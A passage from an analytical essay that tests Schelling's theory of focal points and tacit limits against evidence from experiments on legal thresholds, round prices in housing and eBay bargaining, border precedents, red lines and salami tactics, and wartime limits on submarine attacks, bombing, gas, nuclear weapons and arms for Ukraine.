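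In a second experiment, Yoeli and colleagues gave 578 people real money. Participants learned that a player had chosen either a fair die or one that made a partner much more likely to lose. The partner could lose 25 or 50 cents. Some participants could pay to punish the player, while others were in the partner's position and could pay to avoid the roll.

The size of the possible loss had a larger effect on what people paid to protect themselves than on what they paid to punish. Unfairness increased both payments. The model predicts this pattern, but the punishers in this game acted alone, so they had no other punisher to match. The result supports the model only if people carry over habits from situations where others have to join in. The sample was also too small to show that the contrast between punishment and self-protection was greater for amounts than for unfairness.

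### Numbers written into law

Many laws turn a scale into two categories. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) uses a limit of 0.08 per cent alcohol in the blood for British drivers. A driver with 0.079 per cent is within that limit and one with 0.081 per cent is committing an offence, though the two are practically equally drunk. If people judge the second driver much more harshly, the law is probably the reason, because nothing else changes abruptly at that point.

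Lane and colleagues tested five such limits on 1,248 people in Britain. Participants read about one person's behaviour in each situation, just inside or just outside the law, and rated its social appropriateness on a four-point scale that the researchers scored from –1 to 1. Some could earn £30 by matching the most common rating in their group, as in Schelling's trials. Others could earn the same amount by guessing the most common opinion among people who had answered without that reward.

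| Behaviour | Legal limit | Drop in rating from just inside to just outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sex with a younger person | 16 years | 0.74–0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a youth | 18 years | 0.86–1.10 |
| Bringing in undeclared cash | €10,000 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.08% blood alcohol | 0.38–0.61 |
| Speeding on a motorway | 70 mph | 0.27–0.78 |

The ranges cover the different groups of participants and ways of asking. For the first three limits, crossing the line lowered ratings by up to half the length of the scale, while equally small changes on the same side of the line made almost no difference. The law had led people to perceive a difference of degree as a difference in kind. For example, participants judged it unacceptable for a shopkeeper to sell alcohol to a customer aged 17 years and 11 months, but much more acceptable if the customer was two months older.

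The two driving limits, on speed and blood alcohol, had weaker effects, and among students the break at the speed limit was not statistically reliable. Participants thought that police would find these quantities harder to measure accurately and that drivers were more likely to exceed the limits by accident. People who held these beliefs tended to show smaller breaks. This fits the models in which a numerical limit works better when everyone can tell which side of it a case falls on. But difficulty of measurement cannot fully explain the weaker effects, because the speed limit produced one of the strongest breaks among 248 students in China.

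Participants who were trying to match each other might have called everything illegal "inappropriate", whatever they thought people really believed. This is unlikely to explain the results, because Lane and colleagues found similar breaks when they asked for personal opinions.

They then tested whether any prominent number would have the same effect as a legal limit. Another 1,554 people read stories that mentioned a proposed limit as well as the legal one. For instance, a petition called for a speed limit of 75 mph and described higher speeds as inappropriate. In seven of ten tests, the proposed limit created no reliable break. In one there was a small drop, and in another approval rose slightly beyond the limit. Only a blood-alcohol limit of 0.075 per cent, backed by a panel of scientists, had as much effect as the law, and only for one of the two ways of asking the question.

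This is a problem for the claim that a limit needs only to stand out. The stories drew attention to the proposed numbers and explained how to use them, yet most participants ignored the numbers. However, there was already an established legal limit nearby. The experiment shows that a new number seldom displaces an old one that has the force of law, which is harder than introducing a limit where none exists.

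Lane and colleagues explain the effect by what people infer from a breach. A shopkeeper who sells to a customer just under 18 risks a penalty and a criminal record for the same small profit as a legal sale, so observers conclude that the shopkeeper cares less about others. In a further experiment with 2,767 people, participants expected someone just outside a legal limit to be less honest than someone just inside it, and usually less trustworthy. On this explanation, people treat a small excess over a written limit as meaningful only if exceeding it has consequences. Between states, the other parties have to impose those consequences.

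### From respondents to governments

Public opinion can affect what governments do. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which British members of parliament changed their views after seeing polls, and in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. A leader who expects an outcry over a nuclear or chemical strike has a reason to avoid one even if it would be militarily useful.

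Survey respondents lack secret intelligence, do not answer to allies, and lose nothing if they choose badly. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that theoretical flaws in research on public attitudes limit what it can explain about why governments have not used nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports variations on the Iran scenario, finds that judgements depend heavily on context and personality. It warns against assuming that leaders will behave predictably in a limited war or avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

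The weapon surveys also mainly asked Americans what they would approve of, whereas a limit depends on what each government expects the other to do. The method Lane and colleagues used comes closer to measuring such expectations, because it rewards people for predicting others' judgements. Researchers could adapt it by asking officials from two rival states to judge a deployment of ten or eleven missiles, with and without a treaty limit of ten, and to predict how the other side's officials would answer.

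## Evidence from prices and borders

The buyer and seller of a house bargain over a single number, often the largest sum either has negotiated. If Schelling was right about where bargaining ends, final prices should bunch at figures that stand out. Borders are a harder test of his argument about limits, because a border has to last after the two sides have settled on it.

### Round prices for houses

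Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015), in *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, found sharp spikes at round prices in a large set of American home sales, especially at multiples of $50,000. Englmaier, Roider and colleagues (2023), in *Round-Number Effects in Real Estate Prices*, repeated the analysis with 5.38 million German property sales from 2003 to 2022, about 30 per cent of the country's total. Among homes that sold for whole thousands of euros, they estimated how many extra sales there were at rounder prices.

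| Type of price | Example | Extra sales at each such price |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of €5,000 | €395,000 | 2,992 |
| Multiple of €10,000 | €390,000 | 5,837 |
| Multiple of €50,000 | €400,000 | 9,510 |

Without any effect of roundness, their model predicts 1,617 sales at €400,000. The extra 9,510 bring the total to nearly seven times as many.

Roundness in these figures is a matter of degree, since sales rise with each step from multiples of 5,000 to multiples of 50,000. No single break separates round prices from ordinary ones, which is a problem for a defender of the tacit-only reading who wants to count round figures as different in kind from their neighbours. The obvious figures also vary by country. American prices cluster at multiples of $25,000, but German home prices show no clear extra clustering at multiples of €25,000. Englmaier and colleagues suggest that Americans are more used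 to thinking in quarters, and mention the quarter-dollar coin, which has no euro equivalent.

Pope and colleagues concluded that neither sellers' list prices nor rounding for convenience could easily explain the spikes in sales at round prices, although round prices are easier to say and remember. Where they had list prices, homes that sold at round prices had rarely been listed at those prices, so the round price must usually have emerged during the negotiation. But a buyer and seller whose offers are already close may also round off because further haggling isn't worth the trouble, and it is hard to distinguish this from a focal point using sales records.

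Personal habit probably matters too. Ross and Zhou (2021), in *Loss Aversion in Housing Sales Prices*, treated a round mortgage amount as a sign that a seller was drawn to round numbers. These sellers were also more reluctant to sell at a loss. A borrower who likes round mortgages may also like round sale prices, without thinking about what the buyer expects.

Experience weakens the effect. In the German data, 35.5 per cent of people buying a flat to live in paid a multiple of €5,000, compared with 25.5 per cent of those buying a flat to let, who were presumably more professional. If prices were spread evenly over whole thousands, the share would be 20 per cent. Professionals may know more precisely what a flat is worth and so have less need of an obvious figure. The same might be true of diplomats who negotiate for a living.

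If buyers and sellers settled on round prices when they would otherwise have agreed on a nearby figure, there should be fewer sales just above and below round prices. Englmaier and colleagues looked for this pattern around multiples of €50,000 and found no reliable shortage. They suggest that prices just under a round figure also attract buyers, and that sellers in a rising market had little reason to round down.

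House sales, like Schelling's own numerical examples, show that people can settle on a point on a scale. Nearly two-thirds of the owner-occupiers paid something other than a multiple of €5,000, so a settlement doesn't need a conspicuous number when people can talk and a court will enforce the contract. Rivals with no court to enforce an agreement have to rely on each other's expectations.

### Haggling online

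Sellers on eBay can name an asking price and invite buyers to bargain, and each side may then make up to three offers. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015) analysed 10.5 million such listings for collectibles such as coins, stamps and toys. Items listed at a multiple of $100 received offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than items at nearby prices but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell.

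Backus and colleagues think sellers who want a quick sale choose round prices to signal that they will take less. Sellers with round asking prices were more likely to accept a given offer, but they may instead have had worse goods. To test this, the researchers compared British and American buyers' offers on items that British sellers had priced in pounds and that also appeared on the American site. When a British buyer saw a price of £100, an American saw a dollar price that was not round for the same item. The researchers concluded from the comparison that roundness itself had an effect.

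Another explanation for round prices is ignorance. In *The Numbers Game*, Mateen, Qian and colleagues found that round list prices for American homes came from inexperienced or uninformed sellers. But ignorance can't fully explain round prices on eBay, where even the most experienced sellers often used them.

These results partly contradict Schelling's remark that a car salesman whose price ends in an odd $7.63 is inviting the customer to knock it off. On eBay, precise asking prices held up better than round ones. Bargaining may naturally end at a round number, but opening with one may still be weak because the other side can take it for a rough estimate. A government that opens with a round limit might give the same impression.

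The best field evidence for Schelling's account comes from offers that split the difference. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied 88 million eBay listings, more than 25 million of which drew offers. People often proposed the midpoint between their own last offer and the other side's, and these proposals were more likely to succeed than some more generous ones. Suppose a buyer has offered $60 and the seller wants $100. Sellers were more likely to accept offers like $80, the midpoint, than offers like $82, even though $82 is better for the seller.

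Schelling's reasoning about the negotiator who drops from 50 per cent to 49 could explain this, because a buyer who offers $82 has passed the obvious stopping place and may go higher. Backus and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a preference for fairness. The data fit both explanations, but the midpoint is an odd standard under either one because it depends on the bargainers' own earlier offers. A buyer who had started at $40 would have moved it to $70.

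Bargainers on eBay often agree on a price with few words or none, although messages help. The German site did not allow messages with offers until May 2016. In *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, Backus and Tadelis (2020) report that when the site introduced them, the chance of success rose by 7 per cent for people who chose to send one. The gain built up over about four weeks as sellers learned what to write. This evidence is only a mild challenge to the tacit-only reading, because an offer of $80 is already an explicit proposal, which enemies in a war may be unable to make.

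### Borders that follow older lines

In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) examined the new international borders that secession, partition and force produced in the twentieth century. For most of these borders, governments reused earlier administrative frontiers instead of dividing people by nationality or seeking terrain that was easy to defend. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, for example, the boundaries between its republics became international borders.

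Borders that followed an earlier frontier had fewer territorial disputes afterwards, were much less likely to have armed confrontations, and became stable much faster. Carter and Goemans argue that an old frontier gives negotiators a line to settle on in the short term, and in the long term helps people on both sides coordinate on whose rules apply where.

This is better evidence about limits than house prices are, because neighbouring states could gain by moving a border and no court can reliably stop them. But it does not compare differences in kind with points on a scale. An old frontier may follow a river, or a line of longitude that a colonial official chose arbitrarily. After fifty years of separate taxes and courts, even the arbitrary line separates two places that people regard as different. The legal limits that Lane and colleagues studied changed people's judgements in a similar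 way.

Old borders may last because they are conspicuous, but two other explanations could produce the same statistics. The first is that roads, land registers, courts and markets have adapted to an old border, so moving it would disrupt them. Carter and Goemans (2018), in *International trade and coordination*, found evidence for this in trade. New borders that followed a precedent did little damage to existing economic networks, or even restored them, while borders without one disrupted them fundamentally. If this is the main reason old borders last, a new limit won't be as durable just because both sides can see it.

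Old borders that people remember but no longer use help to separate these two explanations. *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* reports that more territorial claims emerged in areas with a larger number of different past borders, and that a tendency towards armed conflict in those areas did not explain the pattern. Most abandoned borders have no customs posts or courts left, so they seem to influence governments as precedents. Having several of them also seems to cause trouble, as the many houses did on Schelling's map with one crossroads. But a border that has moved often may also have left people on the wrong side of it, which would give governments another reason to make claims.

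The remaining explanation is that negotiators reused old frontiers where conflict was unlikely anyway. They had a choice, since after the First World War they also drew borders in Europe and the Near East on strategic, economic and ethnographic grounds. If they kept the old line where relations were calm and drew a new line where armies had just fought over the old one, the new borders would see more disputes even if their position made no difference. Researchers can adjust for measured differences such as earlier wars, but not for everything the negotiators knew. A cleaner test would need borders that outsiders had placed for reasons unrelated to the risk of conflict.

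The border data therefore support the conspicuousness reading only if precedent counts as a way of standing out, and part of the effect probably comes from institutions. The data provide little evidence about the tacit-only reading because governments negotiated many of these borders openly.

### Gaps in red lines

A red line is a limit that one state sets for another, backed by a threat to respond if the other crosses it. Many states have gained territory without openly defying a red line. In a fait accompli, a state takes a limited gain without asking and leaves the other side to accept the loss or escalate. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) compares a state's options to those of an armed robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, demand it at gunpoint, or snatch it and run, as a state does in a fait accompli.

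In an earlier study, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) collected data on all land grabs since 1918. States gained territory far more often by seizing it than by pressing another state to hand it over. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a grey area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. Altman found that these seizures were more likely than others to succeed without starting a war.

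Schelling's favourite natural line, the river, can leave this kind of gap, because a border that follows a river may not settle who owns the islands in it. China and the Soviet Union fought over one of them, Zhenbao or Damansky, in 1969. Altman counts this as one of only two occasions when nuclear powers have fought each other. (The other was the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999.)

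The two-thirds figure would be more informative alongside the share of all borders that are ambiguous. Ambiguous stretches probably make up a small part of the world's borders, and if so, states were singling them out. But two states may also leave a border vague because both want the land, and they might have fought over it even if the line had been clear.

Altman's theory identifies four weaknesses in red lines, including arbitrariness and imprecision. If a line is arbitrary, a defender who responds to a small breach seems to be fighting over nothing and has no good answer to Schelling's question, "If not here, where?" If a line is imprecise, the two sides can disagree about whether anyone has crossed it. This matters for Schelling's claim because limits of degree and limits of kind tend to have different weaknesses. "No more than 137 missiles" is precise but arbitrary, while "no attacks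 on cities" has an obvious rationale but, as Schelling saw, is imprecise. A limit of 100 missiles would be easier to remember than 137 but only a little less arbitrary.

### Salami tactics

Salami tactics divide one fait accompli into a series of smaller ones. Suppose a state wants twelve of its neighbour's villages, each worth 1 to the neighbour, and the neighbour would lose 10 by fighting a war to keep them. If the state tried to take all twelve at once, the neighbour would fight. If it takes one, the neighbour loses less by giving up the village than by fighting, and the same is true of the next.

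A neighbour that foresaw every seizure would fight over the first or second village, when 12 or 11 were still at stake. By the fourth, only nine are left, and losing them would be less bad than a war. The neighbour therefore has to act early, when it has the least evidence that more seizures will follow. A line with an obvious rationale can help, because crossing it reveals something about the other side's intentions that taking one more village does not.

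In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) identifies five conditions that make such tactics attractive: retaliation would be damaging, the victim is unlikely to reverse a seizure, each seizure is easy, the expanding state can calm fears that it will take more, and there is more to take. One of his cases is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. According to Inkstick Media's *Beneath the State*, the United States stayed short of open war until the situation had changed enough for a negotiated handover.

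The method can also weaken a commitment without taking any land. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, gives the example of North Korea, which tests the alliance between South Korea and the United States with attacks too small to provoke retaliation.

Even a sharp difference in kind does not prevent such probing. An aircraft is either inside a country's airspace or outside it, yet Russian aircraft have entered Danish and Estonian airspace, and Belarusian helicopters have entered Poland's. A commentary from CEPA, a research organisation that studies European security, points out that governments can dismiss each incident as an accident, and that using force at some arbitrary point would look disproportionate. The governments still had to decide how deep or frequent an intrusion had to be before they would respond. In Schelling's argument, a difference in kind is necessary for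 a tacit limit but not sufficient.

Announcing a red line publicly doesn't solve this problem. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) warn that an adversary can ignore it, as Syria did with the American warning about chemical weapons. They still advise governments not to give up red lines altogether.

Altman's two detailed cases suggest that probing tends to stop short of open fire. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin without firing on anyone. The Western powers flew in supplies, which the Soviet forces could have stopped only by shooting down the planes. Each side looked for a move that would leave the other to fire first. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly shipped missiles to the island, and the United States responded with a naval blockade, again without attacking. The line between manoeuvring and open fire is a difference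 in kind, and both governments treated it as more important than the number of ships or missiles. A Soviet crew in Cuba still crossed it by shooting down an American reconnaissance plane and killing its pilot, but President Kennedy chose not to retaliate.

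## Limits in war that held and limits that failed

In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments could still avoid open fire, but once a war has begun, the two sides have to find limits within the fighting. People remember the limits that lasted, such as the absence of gas from the European battlefields of the Second World War, and tend to forget the ones that collapsed. Any feature the surviving limits share will then look like the reason they survived, even if the forgotten limits had it too.

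Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, compared one limit that held with two that failed. Between the wars, governments had singled out three methods of fighting as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. In 1939 Britain and Germany both recognised limits on all three and wanted to keep them, although they thought each method had military value. Each limit marked a difference in kind, and all three applied to the same two enemies in the same war.

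| Limit | Written basis | An early breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sinking of merchant ships without protecting the people on board | Rules of 1930, reaffirmed in 1936 | A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia*, September 1939 | Germany largely dropped the limit against Britain by October 1939, and Britain followed in spring 1940 |
| No bombing of civilians | No treaty, but an understanding at the start of the war | British bombers hit Mönchengladbach, May 1940 | Both sides were bombing cities by September 1940 |
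| No gas | Geneva Protocol of 1925 and pledges in 1939 | Polish troops used mustard gas at Jasło, September 1939 | Britain and Germany never used gas against each other in battle |

(Germany had also bombed Warsaw in September 1939. Historians disagree about whether Warsaw counted as a defended city, which would have made it a permissible target.)

Treaties don't explain which limit survived. In a passage that Isegoria reprinted, Schelling said the Geneva Protocol only gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to. The submarine rules were just as formal and collapsed first, which supports his view.

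### The submarine rules

Under these rules, a submarine normally had to surface, stop a merchant ship and search it before sinking it, which exposed the submarine to aircraft and warships. Hitler ordered his captains to comply because he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States. Unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War.

On the evening of 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser that was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, the *Athenia* had its lights on and was not zigzagging, the evening was clear, and the submarine was close enough for the captain to see that the ship carried no guns. Britain called the attack deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke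 the spirit of the rules. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked their superiors for permission to attack freely.

The difference between a warship and a merchant ship is one of kind, but a captain looking through a periscope at night may have to guess which he is seeing. A German naval staff memorandum of September 1939 proposed to exploit this. Captains would have silent approval to sink darkened ships in areas where only British vessels operated, as long as they wrote in their logs that they had mistaken them for warships. (German officers later testified that the navy never forwarded the proposal.)

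In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* and surfaced to stop it, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was in fact carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it without warning.

Legro attributes the contrast to organisational culture, meaning each service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. The German submarine force had trained to attack trade aggressively. The British navy believed in battleships and regarded submarine attacks on trade as a method for weaker powers. The two captains faced the same rule and a similar opportunity, so the clarity of the rule cannot explain the difference.

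### How the bombing limit eroded

When war broke out, Britain and France promised to bomb only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word". British military planners had just concluded that bombing a populated area in the hope of hitting a legitimate target was clearly illegal, according to Shepherd Express's review of Richard Overy's *The Bombers and the Bombed*. By May 1940, according to the review, the British air force was bombing German cities with little regard for whether it hit military targets.

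Sallagar's RAND study *The Road to Total War* (1969) traced the steps between these two positions. In July 1939 the British chiefs of staff listed four possible policies. The mildest allowed attacks only on warships at sea, and the next allowed attacks on purely military targets. The third allowed attacks on targets, such as oil plants, that were "as closely related as possible" to purely military ones. The harshest allowed attacks on whatever would damage the German war effort most, however many civilians died.

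"Purely military" marks a difference in kind, but before the war began the planners had written "as closely related as possible" into the policy. That phrase explicitly makes the limit a matter of degree, because almost every factory, railway and power station has some connection with the armed forces.

Technical problems weakened the limit before any minister chose to relax it. In December 1939 German fighters inflicted heavy losses on British bombers flying by day over the North Sea. The bombers were safer at night, but their crews could rarely find or hit a precise target in the dark. They needed large, conspicuous targets, many of which were in towns.

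On 14 May 1940, four days after Germany attacked in the West, German aircraft bombed Rotterdam while the city was negotiating its surrender. Early reports put civilian casualties at 30,000. Sallagar puts the dead at 980 and says that the German commander on the ground had fired red flares to try to turn the bombers back. Ministers in London knew none of this on 15 May, when the cabinet authorised attacks on industry in the Ruhr. Almost a hundred bombers set out that night.

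The Christian Science Monitor's review of *The Bombers and the Bombed* describes the new policy as "unrestricted air warfare". In Sallagar's account, ministers still believed they were approving attacks on industry and could stop escalating whenever they chose. They were also responding to the collapse of the French front, and he thinks Britain would eventually have begun such attacks even without Rotterdam. He calls the decision the last identifiable firebreak, strategists' term for a barrier between one level of violence and the next.

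A series of bombing directives loosened the limit further. In June 1940 the air force added industrial targets less closely connected to the armed forces, and even forests. In October it told crews to pick industrial targets in large towns, where the raids would have the greatest effect on the population. In February 1942 the cabinet made the morale of German civilians the main aim of the campaign. Sallagar found that the changes often ratified what crews were already doing. Ministers could have stopped this loosening by ending the offensive, but bombing was almost the only way they had of attacking Germany.

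The British government moved its own limit on bombing in small steps, each of which solved a practical problem. No enemy was using salami tactics against Britain. A historian can date the first breach of the submarine rules to a single evening, but could argue for May, August or September 1940, or February 1942, as the end of the bombing limit.

### Accidents, reprisals and excuses

Germany at first ignored the British raids. Legro reports that Hitler allegedly dismissed them as the work of someone who had lost his head, or of an air force acting on its own. German air doctrine focused on supporting the army, and the air force was busy doing that in France.

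On the night of 24 August 1940, about a dozen German bombers aiming for an aircraft factory and oil tanks outside London bombed the city by mistake. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London without his permission. The damage was light and four people died, but Britain sent bombers to Berlin the next night and three more times that month. On 7 September Germany attacked London with about 300 bombers and 600 fighters.

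This sequence looks like a tacit agreement breaking down through a mistake and a series of reprisals. Sallagar and Legro disagree about whether Britain misunderstood the first raid. Sallagar argues that the British had to assume it was deliberate, since German aircraft had already bombed other port cities and an invasion seemed close. Legro suspects that Prime Minister Winston Churchill knew or guessed that it was an accident. Churchill had discussed bombing Berlin in July and set a planning date of 1 September.

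The political scientist George Quester, who studied wartime bombing as bargaining between enemies, suggested another motive. As Legro summarises his argument, Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke attacks on London and so give the British fighter bases a rest. The Germans did shift their attacks to London, but Legro finds little direct evidence that Churchill planned it. Sallagar objected that on 24 August the fighter force was not yet in the desperate condition it reached two weeks later.

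Hitler may also have been looking for an excuse to attack London. Sallagar argues that he needed something dramatic to replace the invasion he had threatened but could not carry out, and that he would probably have attacked London even without the raids on Berlin as a pretext.

If either leader wanted to bomb cities for reasons of his own, the limit's collapse is weaker evidence of how well people can recognise a line. The limit failed partly because it no longer served at least one side's interests, and making it clearer would not have fixed that. A clearer limit might still have made it harder for the British government to reach the point of bombing cities without noticing.

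### Gas incidents that both sides played down

The limit on gas also had breaches and accidents, but neither side used them as a reason to escalate. Several German soldiers were injured or killed when Polish troops used mustard gas to defend the bridge at Jasło in 1939. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors decided that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen and did not pursue the matter.

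The worst accident happened at Bari in Italy in December 1943. German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the Allies had brought in case Germany used gas first. Gas spread through the harbour and town. Legro puts the civilian deaths at about 1,000, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies censored reports, and when they could no longer keep the accident secret, they prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first. After a German shell released gas from an Allied depot at Anzio, the Allied commander told his German counterpart that the release was an accident, and the German commander accepted the explanation.

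Schelling expected a first breach to look like a decision, and a side that left a breach unanswered to concede something new. These armies left several incidents unanswered, and the limit held. The simplicity of "no gas" may have helped, because after each incident both sides knew which rule they were returning to. After the first Ruhr raids, Britain had no equally obvious rule to return to. But this simplicity does not explain why commanders wanted to keep the limit.

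Legro again explains the outcome by organisational culture. The German army relied on fast movement, and gas slowed troops down and filled supply lines with special equipment. British officers disliked the technical specialists that gas warfare required, and the air force did not want gas to displace its high explosives and incendiaries. Legro compares seven situations across the three kinds of warfare. His theory predicts the outcome in all seven, while the view that armed forces always push for escalation predicts three.

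Legro's score of seven out of seven is less impressive because he judged both the cultures and the outcomes, and already knew what had happened. His explanation is also hard to separate from military usefulness, since an army that avoids gas because it slows an advance may be making a sensible calculation. But he has some evidence against this. In 1942 British commanders ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China, partly because India was vulnerable to gas attacks. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but they still refused to accept that Japan had used gas.

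Fear of retaliation must have mattered too, since both sides had large stocks of gas. But gas worked best as a surprise, so the same fear could have tempted either side to strike first. Fear of retaliation also does less to explain why Germany still did not use gas in 1945, when its government was about to fall.

A taboo can work without everyone sharing the moral horror behind it. Horror can't have been decisive for Hitler's government, which murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that neither the cruelty of gas nor its military drawbacks fully explain why it acquired a special status. He traced that status through decades of politics, beginning with a ban on asphyxiating shells at the Hague conference of 1899. Legro's comparison with flamethrowers shows that the special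 status of gas has little to do with suffering. The Allies burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves, while some people considered it illegitimate to use gas for the same purpose.

If Price is right, earlier attempts to ban gas helped create the difference in kind that later made a ban easier to keep. Old frontiers and legal age limits seem to have gained force in a similar way.

### More than eighty years without nuclear use

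No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation can explain much of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union once both had large arsenals. That explanation is less convincing where only one side had the bomb. The United States did not use nuclear weapons again during its monopoly, which lasted until 1949, or later against North Vietnam. The Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan. Both governments may have worried about how another nuclear power would react, but neither North Vietnam nor the Afghan resistance could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

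The United States may also have had little military need for nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and two other physicists studied the question for the Pentagon in 1967. They concluded that small nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage there and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons. But military need depends partly on the restraint itself, because a government that expects worldwide condemnation will find a weapon less useful than its physical effects suggest.

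The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation and lack of need do not fully explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. She examined American decisions up to the Gulf War of 1991 and found that many officials came to see nuclear use as wrong, not just unwise. Some of the strongest evidence for this taboo comes from people who resented it. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told colleagues that the United States should break down what he called a false distinction between atomic and other weapons. His wish to remove the distinction suggests that it affected policy.

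These explanations are more compatible than they seem. People who find nuclear weapons abhorrent need a category to attach that feeling to, and governments that fear retaliation need to know what will provoke it. The line between nuclear and other weapons serves both purposes. The limit of no nuclear use has lasted, but that doesn't show that a limit of degree, such as "nothing above one kiloton", would have failed, because no nuclear-armed states have fought a war under one.

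Eighty years without nuclear use is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because leaders were strongly tempted to use nuclear weapons on only a few occasions and the years are not independent tests. Schelling thought the non-use of nuclear weapons in Korea had set a precedent. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of nineteen years without nuclear use, and Schelling later wrote that those years were part of the reason restraint continued. If a country had used nuclear weapons even once in the early years after 1945, the record might have been very different.

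Two governments may also both believe in a difference in kind but disagree about where it lies. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021) distinguishes a firebreak based on means from one based on effects. Suppose one state destroys missile bases deep inside another with ordinary explosives. A government that looks at means will think the war is still conventional, but one that looks at effects may think its enemy has already done what a nuclear strike would do, and respond accordingly.

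In the 1960s, Brodie made the related complaint that the firebreak theory relied too mechanically on whether someone had crossed a barrier and neglected what the enemy was trying to achieve. The incidents at Jasło and Bari support him in one respect, because commanders on both sides cared more about the enemy's probable intentions than about whether gas had been released.

### An American warning with a quantity in it

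In August 2012 President Obama warned the Syrian government that the United States would change its calculations if it saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving around or being used. The line between chemical and other weapons was about as clear as any in war, but "a whole bunch" made the limit depend on a vague amount.

Small attacks followed in the spring of 2013. In April the White House said, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. By June it estimated that chemical attacks had killed between 100 and 150 people, and it promised more support to the Syrian opposition. On 21 August rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States put the death toll at 1,429, though other governments gave lower figures. Obama prepared a military strike but asked Congress to approve it first. Before Congress voted,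 Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove and destroy Syria's chemical weapons.

The sequence resembles salami tactics, and the phrase "a whole bunch" may have suggested that Syria could use a little gas unpunished. But nobody has shown that the wording influenced the Syrian commanders. Obama was also reluctant to enter another war in the Middle East, and might have reacted just as cautiously to the small attacks if he had said "any". The early evidence was also uncertain, because a few people with symptoms of gas poisoning do not prove which side attacked them. Even under a rule of "none", Obama would have had to judge how much proof was enough.

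The scale of chemical attacks continued to matter after the disarmament deal. Syrian forces carried out many small attacks with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that governments may lawfully own but not use as a weapon. The United States bombed Syrian targets in April 2017 and again in April 2018, each time after an attack that killed dozens of people. This fits poorly with Hoffman and colleagues' starting idea that governments punish the use of chemical weapons no matter how few people die.

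The limit still had some force. The Syrian government had just killed far more people with ordinary weapons, but it gave up most of its chemical arsenal because of the reaction to one attack, at Ghouta. The use of chemical weapons drew attention that the overall death toll had not, and the size of the attack affected whether anyone acted.

### Western arms for Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments had to decide how far they could help Ukraine without entering the war. In March, President Biden said that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. The main Western limit became sending weapons but not soldiers, a distinction Schelling had noticed in earlier conflicts.

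Within that limit, the supplies grew in steps. The first weapons were mostly portable anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles. Heavy artillery came in the spring of 2022, Western tanks and British cruise missiles in 2023, and F-16 fighter aircraft in 2024. The maximum range of the American rockets and missiles sent to Ukraine also grew, from about 80 kilometres in mid-2022 to about 165 in October 2023 and 300 the following spring.

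Lopate and Braumoeller (2022), in *Western Leaders Ought to Take Escalation Over Ukraine Seriously*, described growing pressure to "do more" only a few months into the war. Russian officials issued many warnings. In September 2022 the foreign ministry said that supplying longer-range missiles would cross a red line and make the United States a party to the conflict. Two years later, President Putin said that letting Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles into Russia would mean NATO countries were at war with Russia. When Biden gave permission in November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro and loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons, but it did not attack a NATO country.

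Russia often gave Western governments a reason for their next step. Vandenbroeck points out that Biden eased the restrictions on long-range missiles only after Ukrainian troops were already operating inside Russia and North Korean troops were arriving at the front in large numbers. Each step could therefore look like a response rather than a new escalation, which may have made it less provocative.

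Critics of Western caution concluded, in Vandenbroeck's summary, that only open and direct participation by NATO was truly off-limits for Putin. The events up to November 2024 are consistent with this but don't prove it. The risk of escalation may have been real even though it didn't materialize, and Russia might have reacted differently if the West had sent everything in the first month. The gradual pace may have given Russia time to adjust to each step, but it also gave Ukraine less help when it needed it.

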